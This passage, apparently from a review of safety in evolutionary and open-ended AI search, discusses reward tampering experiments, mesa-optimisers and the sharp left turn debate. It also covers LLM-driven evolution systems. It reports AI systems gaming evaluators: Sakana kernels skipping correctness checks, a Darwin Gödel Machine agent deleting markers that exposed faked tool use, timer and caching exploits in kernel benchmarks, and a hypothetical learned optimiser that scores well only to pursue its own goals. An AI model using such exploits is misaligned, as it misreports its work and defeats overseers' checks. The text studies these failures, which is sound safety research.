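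The designer of a novelty search can still make mistakes, most likely in the behaviour description. If it records only where the robot stops, a robot that breaks a vase on the way counts as identical to one that doesn't. But if the description also includes the number of broken vases, novelty search would reward a robot for breaking more vases than any robot before it, and MAP-Elites would look for the best cleaner among the robots that break seven. MAP-Elites would also keep a separate cell for the best cleaner that breaks none.

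Local competition and MAP-Elites still use a fitness function, so the usual problem of unintended outcomes remains within each neighbourhood or cell.

### Two worlds where tampering pays

In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) tested whether diversity protects against reward tampering, in which a candidate changes its reward function or the information the function receives. The experiment used two small grid worlds from a public set of AI safety tests. In each world, a neural network chose one of four moves at each of 100 steps. The search had access to the network's reward but not to a safety score that the experimenter also recorded.

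The first world resembles the grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier. It has one diamond, three rocks, a goal area and two switches. At each step, the reward rises by 1 if the diamond is in the goal and falls by 1 for each rock there. One switch reverses the sign for the diamond and the other reverses it for rocks. The safety score always uses the original signs. Pushing only the diamond into the goal earns at most 93 on both the reward and the safety score, but flipping the rock switch and pushing everything into the goal earns a reward of up to 300.

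The difference between the two scores measures the effect of tampering. A candidate with a reward of 100 and a safety score of 20 gained 80 points by tampering. For example, it might flip the rock switch, keep the diamond in the goal for 60 steps and keep one rock there for 40. Its reward is 60 + 40 = 100 and its safety score is 60 − 40 = 20. The 80 points consist of the 40 that the candidate received for the rock and the 40 that it should have lost.

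In the second world, the task is to water tomato plants by walking over them. A watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, and each plant that looks watered earns 0.02 points per step. Stepping on one square makes every plant look watered. A candidate that goes straight there and stays earns 54.19, the highest possible reward. The safety score counts only plants that are actually watered, and reinforcement learners trained directly on it reach about 15.

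The safety score measures how well a candidate does the task, not whether it hurts anyone. A candidate that stands still in the first world scores zero, though it harms no one. In the second world, a plant that starts watered contributes about 0.6 points on average before it dries, even if it is never visited, so eight such plants would give an idle candidate about 5 points.

Nilsen compared novelty search, local competition and MAP-Elites with NEAT, a standard method that evolves neural networks for reward alone and protects variety only in their structure. All four used the same mutations and crossover, and each version ran ten times with a million evaluations per run.

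The three diversity methods used two kinds of behaviour description. The task-specific ones recorded the final positions of the diamond and rocks in the first world, and the number of plants watered and squares visited in the second. The general one listed all 100 moves, which requires no knowledge of the task. That list is too long for MAP-Elites, since even two divisions in each of 50 dimensions give about a million billion cells. MAP-Elites instead used how often the candidate chose each of the four moves. Nilsen divided each count into ten ranges, which gives 10,000 cells, but because the counts must add up to 100, candidates can reach fewer than 800 of those cells if the ranges are equal.

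The table gives the best safety scores in the final populations.

| Algorithm | Diamonds, task-specific | Diamonds, general | Tomatoes, task-specific | Tomatoes, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT (uses no description) | 0 | – | About 5 | – |
| Novelty search | 93, though some runs lost it | No high scores | Higher than NEAT | About 10 |
| Local competition | 93 in all ten runs | 93 in many runs | Near 15, but not reliably | About 10 |
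| MAP-Elites | 93 in all ten runs | 93 in many runs | Near 15, but not reliably | About 10 |

### Finding an honest solution and keeping it

In the first world, NEAT's main problem was keeping good candidates. Its best safety score started at a decent level and fell to zero as candidates with higher rewards replaced the safer ones. Protecting different network structures did not prevent this, because many different structures can produce the same behaviour. In some runs, novelty search with the general description also found safe solutions after 200,000 to 400,000 evaluations, then lost them.

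Local competition and MAP-Elites kept the best honest solution in every run when they used the task-specific description, because this description placed it and the most successful cheats in different cells. A tampering candidate with the same final layout probably had little chance of beating the honest solution, since flipping a switch gains almost nothing if only the diamond ends up in the goal. Honest solutions remained a minority, however, and the populations' average reward rose while their average safety score fell throughout the runs.

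This separation could not be made with the general description in the tomato world. With local competition, every candidate in the final populations of all ten runs tampered. Their lists of moves differed, but they all reached the same square and stayed there. Tampering was also much easier than watering. Every algorithm except novelty search found the maximum reward within its first 100 evaluations, which left little pressure to learn to water.

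Nilsen concludes that human expertise helps but is not always necessary. The evidence that it is not always necessary comes from the first world, where the best safety scores of the two quality-diversity methods did not differ significantly between the descriptions. But with only ten runs per version, a real difference could easily go undetected. Under the general description, the best safety scores were also declining as the runs went on, so a longer search might have lost the honest solutions altogether.

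Nilsen admits that the task-specific description, a count of watered plants, may be unrealistically specific. An evaluator that could count the plants reliably could use that number as the reward, and the tampering square would then have no effect.

Nilsen suggests that an agent able to change its reward function might also tamper with diversity by changing the function that describes its behaviour. Dozens of robots that cheat in exactly the same way could then each appear to do something new and occupy a separate cell.

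### Choosing from the archive

A population that contains an honest solution is useful only if somebody can identify that solution. A later demonstration on the same populations ranked the candidates by reward and checked them from the top down, discarding each one that cheated until one passed. This procedure found an honest, well-performing solution in every population from the two quality-diversity methods with task-specific descriptions, and it took far fewer evaluations than running the search again.

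In the demonstration, a candidate counted as a cheat if its reward differed from the hidden safety score in any of three evaluations. An engineer in a real office has no hidden score and needs another way to tell whether a cleaner is covering its dirt sensor. Three evaluations can also miss occasional cheating. A candidate that tampers in one run out of ten would pass all three 73% of the time.

Ranking by reward makes the task harder because it puts the most successful cheats first. In the diamond world, the honest solution earns 93, so every tampering candidate that earns more comes before it. Suppose a grid of 10,000 cells contains 3,000 of these and a person takes two minutes to check each one. They would spend 100 hours rejecting cheats before reaching the honest solution. If they wrongly accept one cheat in 1,000, they have a 95% chance of accepting at least one in that time.

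The engineer can do better if they know which behaviour is acceptable. In the diamond world, they could go straight to the archive cell in which only the diamond has reached the goal. The archive is valuable here because a single-objective search would probably have discarded that candidate. But knowing which behaviour is acceptable is much of what the engineer was missing when they wrote the reward function.

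### A person who chooses the parents

People can also make these judgements during the search. In interactive evolution, a person decides which candidates reproduce, so they can reject a robot that breaks a vase even if nobody had thought of vases beforehand. On the website Picbreeder, for example, visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like. Woolley and Stanley discuss Picbreeder alongside novelty search as an example of evolution without a preset objective in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*.

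This takes a lot of human attention. If a person took five seconds to judge each of the million evaluations in one of Nilsen's runs, the run would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can take too much human time to be practical.

Novelty search can reduce the human effort in interactive evolution by carrying out most of the search. *Novelty-Assisted Interactive Evolution of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) combined the two methods, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that early experiments of this kind made the search more efficient. They leave open whether the combination also makes the products safer. They also suggest training a model on human preferences and using it to guide the search, as researchers have done in reinforcement learning. This would save time, but the model would become part of the evaluator, and selection could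 favour candidates that score well because of the model's errors.

Alternatively, a person could judge only the first candidate to reach each cell. With 10,000 cells and five seconds per candidate, this takes about 14 hours. But MAP-Elites keeps replacing the occupants, so a candidate that scores higher by tampering may later displace a harmless first occupant. Reviewing every replacement would catch this, but the time required depends on how often the occupants change.

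A person also judges only what they can see, so if they watch a video of the robot, selection favours whatever looks good in the video.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between controlling an open-ended search and letting it be creative. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so they may discover the technology, but they may also discover and publish more effective weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, so progress will probably be slow.

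There are two opposing views of whether open-ended search can be controlled. One is that its products are so far removed from its starting conditions that predicting the effect of a small change may be impossible. The other is that the search may have higher-level regularities that a designer can use. Experience with living things supports both views. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

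In the animal examples, fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, but nobody chose which toads bred after their release. This suggests that continuing to control selection may matter more than choosing the starting conditions carefully, though a few examples are not enough to establish this.

Some of the disagreement is testable. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar things, the search is fairly predictable from that point. If they diverge, a safety review of one copy is little guide to the others. Researchers could repeat this with different selection pressures to find out which ones reliably steer the results. The 2020 paper makes few confident recommendations and presents these experiments as a way to reach some.

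### Safe now, unsafe later

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems, especially those built on language models, bring distinct risks that researchers should address before widespread deployment.

One definition of an open-ended system requires it to be both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict what it will produce next. The system is novel if an observer who stops learning will always find later products that are harder to predict. It is learnable if an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Random noise on a television is not learnable, because watching it for longer does not improve predictions.

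They then define the risk of a product A, as judged at time t, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h is the harm that A does and M_t is what the observer has learned by then. A product is acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if one product meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it. A firm that certifies the 5,000th robot from a search may therefore learn little about the 6,000th.

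The warning is reasonable, but the definitions don't show that such failures must happen. A system that composes melodies could surprise its listeners forever without hurting them. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment with human values. An ordinary genetic algorithm can also produce a safe candidate and then a dangerous one. But in practice an ordinary search ends, so the firm can test what it returns, whereas an open-ended search may always have another product to test. The formula also measures estimated risk, which can be low simply because the observer doesn't understand the product.

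They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They argue this mostly by example, citing OpenClaw, a system of language-model agents. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This one case doesn't show that growth must always outpace security. A faster and more accurate safety test could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

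*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and has them modify their own code. The developers say that they ran the agents in isolation, monitored them and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They add that the archive provides a traceable record of every modification, and that such a system could in principle work on improving safety itself.

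This partly answers Sheth and colleagues' worry that open-ended systems make particular results hard to trace. The archive shows which change came from which ancestor, but someone still has to work out why it helped. The developers also attribute the system's safety partly to the limits of the language models available at the time, a protection that disappears as models improve.

Sheth and colleagues reply to three objections:

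- Open-ended systems with many agents may develop cooperation without outside control. They answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer and less constrained one, where group behaviour can also amplify failures.
- Open-ended search can make other systems more robust by finding inputs on which they fail. They accept this, but say that the same ability can produce failures that are harder to predict.
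- Safety measures may not work on such systems, or may delay valuable discoveries. They answer that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development.

The last answer is less restrictive than some of their other statements, in which they call for dealing with the risks before further development. The first two objections and replies are compatible, since a search can find weaknesses in one system and create them in another. Which effect is larger probably depends on who uses the results.

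### Where to place the limits

The proposals for making such a search safe restrict different things. The table shows how four of them would apply to a MAP-Elites search for cleaning-robot controllers.

| Standard | What the firm would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden regions | Never test a controller that drives near the stairs | A danger that nobody listed |
| Human review | Have a person inspect each new occupant of a cell | Harm that is hard to see, or more occupants than people can inspect |
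| Containment | Run every test in a simulation with no outside connections | Harm after the firm installs a controller |
| Limits on what leaves | Install only controllers that pass separate tests | Damage during the search, if it runs on real robots |

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of whether a search can avoid forbidden regions. A MAP-Elites search would receive lists of wanted and forbidden cells. It would have to fill the wanted cells with high-scoring candidates without ever discovering one for a forbidden cell. In an easier version, novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without testing one that hits a wall.

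MAP-Elites normally has to evaluate a candidate to determine its cell, so avoiding a forbidden cell requires predicting the cell before evaluation. This matters when the evaluation itself can cause harm. Deleting a robot's controller after a test is too late if the robot has already fallen down the stairs, but deleting a recipe for a poison from a contained archive may be enough if nobody has read it yet.

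Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a certain distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This conflicts with novelty search, which rewards distance, so candidates will tend to collect at the edge of the permitted region. If each candidate that passes a check there becomes a new safe starting point, the region can grow far from where it began. Its safety then depends on every check along the way, as in the searches that expanded a safe region step by step.

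They also propose limiting how much each product may differ from the one before. This gives reviewers time to keep up but does not cap the total change. With a limit of one unit per generation, a search can be 200 units from its starting point after 200 generations.

Containment is the best fit for a search that needs freedom to explore, because the search can then try dangerous candidates without consequences. The products' safety then depends on what the firm releases. For deciding what to release, Ecoffet and colleagues point to existing practices such as the responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities.

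If the search ends and returns one controller, the firm can test it like any other solution. But the longer an open-ended search runs, the more likely it is that the exit test will miss a dangerous candidate. Suppose the search submits ten candidates a day, one in ten is dangerous, and the test misses one in 1,000 dangerous candidates. The chance that at least one dangerous candidate gets out within a year is about 31%. To reduce this to 1%, the test would have to miss no more than about one in 36,000 dangerous candidates.

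## When the products or parts of the search are themselves agents

A test before release examines a controller as it is at that point. If the controller keeps learning after release, its later behaviour depends on what it learns to pursue, which may differ from what the search selected for. Goals can also enter during the search, through a language model that proposes the changes to each candidate.

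### Optimisers that a search produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a good design took place in its inventor's mind. Most evolved controllers aren't optimisers either, because they act without comparing alternatives.

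A search may also produce a controller that plans or learns. Hubinger and colleagues call such a controller a "mesa-optimiser" (from a Greek word for "below"), meaning a learned optimiser with its own objective. They call the process that produced it the base optimiser, and the score used in that process the base objective. The programmers write the base objective but not the learned optimiser's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training.

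The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent skilfully navigates to the red objects instead of the doors.

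Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the learned optimiser's objective to the base objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want. Sims's falling creatures were a failure of outer alignment, because the base objective, distance travelled, was not quite what he wanted. A search with a perfect fitness function can still fail at inner alignment.

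### A forager that learns

Suppose a firm evolves a small robot that collects food pellets and uses them for energy. Each candidate lives for 1,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of pellets it collects. The designer supplies a learning rule that makes the robot repeat whatever it finds rewarding, and evolution determines what that is.

Battery foragers find a rise in their charge rewarding. The charge rises only some time after they collect a pellet, so they need 300 steps to learn to forage. Colour foragers find touching red things rewarding. All the pellets are red and the reward is immediate, so they learn in 100 steps. Once they have learned, both types collect a pellet every 10 steps.

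| Conditions | Battery forager | Colour forager |
|---|---|---|
| During evolution: red pellets | 70 pellets | 90 pellets |
| In use: blue pellets and red warning lamps | 70 pellets | 0 pellets |
| In use, after 10,000 steps | 970 pellets | 0 pellets |

Under roulette selection, a population that starts with equal numbers of each type would have about twelve colour foragers for every battery forager after ten generations. Selection favours the wrong objective because that objective is easier to learn from.

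The colour forager fails differently from a robot that is simply bad at foraging. It gets better at reaching the lamps the longer it lives. If someone puts a barrier around a lamp, it may learn a way past, whereas a fixed controller that drives towards red would keep pushing against the barrier.

The fitness function already counts pellets correctly, so rewriting it would not help. Instead, the designer has to realise that colour matters and vary it between evaluations. If a fraction p of the evaluations use blue pellets and red lamps, colour foragers average 90(1 − p) pellets, so p has to be more than about 22% to bring their average below 70.

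### When selection favours a learner

Varying the conditions also makes learned optimisers more likely, according to a simple model by Hubinger and colleagues. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. The base optimiser has P bits to spend on a world with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a product that can do x bits of optimisation for itself costs f(x). The base optimiser spreads the rest over all N situations, so the total for each situation is

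(P − f(x))/N + x

The product's x isn't divided by N, because the product can apply all of its optimisation to whichever situation it is in. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) = x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best x is 1, which raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it helps to explain why a controller for one fixed room gains little from learning while a controller for many rooms may gain a lot.

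They also expect limits on a program's length to favour learned optimisers, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Limits on running time would have the opposite effect. If they are right, the length caps that genetic programmers use against bloat could favour learned optimisers as a side effect.

For a learned optimiser to appear, the search must also be able to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues count genetic algorithms, like gradient descent, as local search, which normally needs a path of gradually improving candidates. There may be no such path to a planning algorithm, because half of one may be no better than none. The foraging example avoids this obstacle because the designer provides the learning rule. A plain search would be much less likely to succeed if it had to produce the rule itself.

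The objective in that example is also easy to inspect, unlike one inside a large neural network. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is hard even to tell whether a network is an optimiser without a precise definition of the term and better ways to interpret networks. In the most worrying case they describe, a learned optimiser understands the base objective and scores well on it only to further its own ends. Its test results would look like those of a well-aligned system. Ofria's digital organisms also behaved differently in the test, but without understanding it.

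### What human evolution is evidence for

Biological evolution selects, roughly, for passing on genes. Plants pass on their genes through fixed responses. Humans plan and learn, but few care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues use this as an example of a base optimiser that produced optimisers with objectives different from its own. They describe it as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

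Other writers use human evolution to support a stronger claim, known as the sharp left turn. On this view, evolution slowly built human brains, whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have improved them directly. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, would likewise create something inside an AI system that improves much faster than training improves it.

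Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human case had a special cause. Animals learn an enormous amount during their lives, but most of it disappears when they die, and each generation changes the genes only slightly. Humans became able to pass on much of what they learned, so their knowledge began to accumulate. Ordinary AI training doesn't repeatedly delete what a network has learned, so preserving that learning can't produce a similar gain.

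The foraging robots would make such a jump if offspring inherited what their parents had learned. A battery forager could then skip its 300 steps of trial and error and collect 100 pellets instead of 70. This large gain would come in a single generation and could happen only once.

Pope's account of animals is simplified, because many species learn from one another. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. The ability to pass on learning therefore can't fully explain the human jump, although humans pass on far more than songbirds do.

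*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes a different step, the inference that explaining one development in human history makes evolution useless as evidence. It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This is a fair objection to the word "no" in Pope's title. But if we know what caused that development, we can check whether the same cause is present in AI training, and the human case is much weaker evidence if it isn't.

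The answer depends on the kind of training:

| | Biological evolution | Evolving controllers that learn | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes, which shape the brain indirectly | Starting weights, learning rules or internal rewards | The weights that produce the behaviour |
| Feedback | Survival and reproduction | One score for each life | A separate correction for each weight |
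| What happens to learning | Mostly disappears at death | Disappears unless offspring inherit it | Stays in the weights |

Evolved controllers that learn are closely comparable to humans in how they were selected. Selection acts on a whole life and rewards any internal goal that happened to produce a good score. Humans are therefore reasonable evidence that an evolutionary search can select for one thing and produce a learner that pursues another. Unlike nature, a designer can rerun the search under different conditions, for example by changing the colour of the pellets to blue.

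The human case is much weaker evidence about gradient training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which has to describe a brain in compressed form, and that this compression may favour optimisers. Deep learning adjusts weights directly and has no such bottleneck. Even without the human example, two objectives could still agree in training. The agent that sought red things could come from gradient training, and experiments on trained networks can show how often this happens.

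Evolution strategies that adjust a network's weights fall between the last two columns of the table because they receive one score for a whole evaluation but change the weights that produce the behaviour. If the network does not learn during its evaluation, there is no lifetime learning to lose and no separate inner learner to which the analogy could apply.

### When a language model writes the mutations

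In the searches described so far, mutation makes random changes. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on code to make them instead, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. Most systems of this kind repeat the same steps:

1. An archive stores programs and their scores.
2. The system picks one or more programs, usually favouring high scorers.
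3. It puts them in a prompt, often with their scores, error messages or advice from the user.
4. A language model writes a changed program.
5. An automatic evaluator runs the program and scores it, and the program may join the archive.

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use this loop to find algorithms and mathematical objects. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies it to coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. The table draws on comparisons in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) and the description in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

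| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A file of up to hundreds of lines | A coding agent's own code |
| What the model sees | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, feedback and advice | The parent agent's code and test logs |
| Scoring | One measure, at most 20 minutes on one processor | One or more measures, possibly hours on many processors | Share of coding tasks solved |
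| Scale | Millions of model outputs | Thousands of model outputs | 80 new agents in each main run |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent reads its logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The language model inside the agent does not change. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of its working offspring, but never reaches zero. The best agent in the main run solved 50% of a set of software tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent.

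In AlphaEvolve's usual mode for mathematics, the candidates are search programs. Each might get 100 seconds to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. These candidates are optimisers, but the user gives them their objective explicitly, so it is less likely to differ from the evolutionary search's objective than if they had learned their own.

Variation in these systems is no longer blind, because they can use hints that random mutation could not. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small examples of a geometric object called a Nikodym set. When they told it that a smaller size was possible, without saying how to achieve it, it immediately found better constructions and eventually reached that size.

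A language model could also use information about the evaluator. It may recognise a common kind of test from the code in its prompt, or its training data may include ways to defeat such tests. It can also include in one proposal twenty changes that raise the score only in combination, whereas a plain search is unlikely to assemble them from separate mutations.

A model may disable a check without intending to, by suggesting an edit that looks reasonable, and selection will keep the edit because the score rises.

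### Three cases from 2025

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged the exploit after outside tests failed to confirm its speedups.

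In a later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much faults in the tests can affect results. They ran a new version of their method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

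These kernels exploited narrow tests. KernelBench tested each task with inputs of only one shape, and the outputs of some tasks hardly varied, so a kernel could skip part of the calculation or rely on a pattern in the inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's tasks. These included inefficient reference programs, which are easy to beat without exploiting the tests, so gaming may not explain the whole fall from 3.13 to 1.49.

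Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark with more varied inputs and starting conditions. They also used language models to screen kernels for errors before running them. Three of these checkers were right between 73% and 82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels each. This screening can save time on expensive hardware, but it is too unreliable to replace the hardware tests. The best kernels on the new benchmark were up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard code.

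The Darwin Gödel Machine's case came from an attempt to make agents more reliable. The language model in these agents sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not, for instance that it had run tests and they had all passed. To reduce this fake tool use, the developers ran the search for 150 iterations, scoring each agent on three software tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding fake tool use, and up to 2 if it also used real tools every time the model responded.

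To detect fake tool use, the system inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model later imitated the record in its own text, it copied the markers too, and their presence there exposed the fake. One agent reached an average score of 1.67 by catching and removing fake tool use. Another reached the maximum of 2 after only two rounds of changes by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still fake tool use, but the system could no longer detect it.

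This is reward tampering in the sense used earlier, because the agent changed the information that the evaluator received. It could do this because its own code wrote the record. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format, so the edit may have been careless tidying that happened to defeat the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no figures. If the difference is real, the model was using what it could see of the evaluator, because blind mutation would be equally likely to remove the markers whether or not the functions were hidden.

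In the third case, Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited faults in the evaluator instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) would pass because it is zero at each of these points, even though it is negative everywhere in between. Another cause was an evaluator that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

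The paper does not say how often this happened. This is relatively safe in mathematics, because a false construction harms nobody and people can check the result. In one instance, the researchers had another AI system rewrite the proof of a construction so that a computer could fully verify it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another AlphaEvolve study, makes the mathematician responsible for designing checks whose scores reflect the intended mathematics.

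### Longer searches and stronger checks

The cases from 2025 show that gaming happens, but not how much worse it gets as a search continues. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measures this. In thousands of runs, covering three language models and five agent designs, agents optimised against one set of tests while a more realistic set stayed hidden from them.

The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those in a set of algorithm problems. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count any improvement that fails to carry over to the hidden score, so they include ordinary overfitting, where a program accidentally fits the visible tests too closely, as well as exploits. Both mislead a user who relies on the visible score.

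*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also reports the effect of having agents criticise their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score. This lowered the rate of gaming on kernels by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It brought no consistent improvement on the algorithm problems and sometimes made gaming more common.

Changes to the evaluator are more direct. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, describes agents that did part of the work where the timer did not measure it. Others calculated the answer once during the correctness check and reused it during the timed runs, or returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the checker read it. The benchmark now repeats the correctness check with random inputs and clears the chip's cache before every timed run. Such measures stop known exploits, so developers have to add more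 as agents find new ones.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that works on AI research tasks. The inner agent sees only public scores. The system keeps a rewrite if it improves the average score on private data that the inner agent never sees. All versions get the same budget for each task.

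In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the company's agent on four outside benchmarks, which suggests that the private score measured real ability.

The researchers then checked for gaming on kernel problems not used in selection. They counted a kernel as gaming if it was faster by itself but did not bring the expected gain inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the company's agent. There were only 38 test pairs, so this is a drop from 21 cases to 12 in a single series of rewrites. The researchers do not know which rewrite caused the drop, but one added an instruction reminding the model that private data would decide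 the score, which may have helped.

The final version also included a small patch the agent had added to stop one task's scoring script from crashing on every test if a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. This is encouraging, but the repair probably raised the agent's own score, so selection would have favoured it whether or not it made the evaluation more accurate. The repair also means that an agent's code could affect how its private score was produced. The agent that removed the markers had the same kind of influence over its evaluation.

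### When the product becomes the proposer

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the selected agents also write the next changes to themselves. A fault that raises an agent's score may therefore affect both its work and its offspring. For example, if an agent that cuts corners in tests becomes a parent, it may also cut corners when it rewrites itself.

It is uncertain how much better such agents get at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that progress slowed early when the original agent made all the changes. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by replacing the company's outer agent with an evolved one. After three runs of 50 steps with each, the final scores averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the company's. Three runs are too few to show a difference, but they give no sign of accelerating improvement.

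In both systems, the rule for choosing which agents survive stays outside the code that agents can edit. An agent that could change this rule would not need a better score to survive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the procedure for changing agents editable as well. An engineer who uses one of these systems should check whether it can also edit the scoring and the selection rule.

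### What "self-evolving" can mean

People often call such systems "self-evolving", but they also use the word for methods with no evolutionary search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the term to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has an archive, inheritance and selection. It also says that Live-SWE-Agent "evolves", meaning that one agent changes its own tools as it works. Other researchers use the term for reinforcement learning on problems that a model sets itself.

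*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) reports that "unconstrained evolution" makes language models less safe. Liu, Fu and Ho trained three models for 500 steps to improve their reasoning, and measured how often each refused harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22% | 72.13% |

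After training, the first model failed to refuse about 30% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before. But the method in the table, EVOL-RL, is based on GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Qiu and colleagues compared with an evolution strategy. EVOL-RL changes one model's weights by following a gradient. The other method that Liu and colleagues tested also uses gradients, and neither method keeps a population of models or selects which ones reproduce. The paper uses biological language as an analogy, so its results are evidence about reinforcement learning, not about evolutionary search.

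The remedy also relies on gradients. The researchers identified a "safety circuit", made up of less than 2% of the model's internal features, that strongly affects whether the model refuses. Penalising training steps that changed the activity of these features kept refusal rates above 95% with similar gains in reasoning. The paper gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and at the higher value the models could refuse up to 18% of harmless requests.

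An evolutionary search could use the same idea without gradients, because it only needs a number to subtract from each candidate's fitness. Selection might then find models that keep the measured activity steady but refuse less often, so the engineer would still have to test refusals directly.

An evolution strategy could well cause a similar loss of refusals. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies can damage abilities the score doesn't measure, and a mathematics score doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers could test this by training the same three models on the same problems with an evolution strategy and counting the refusals before and after.
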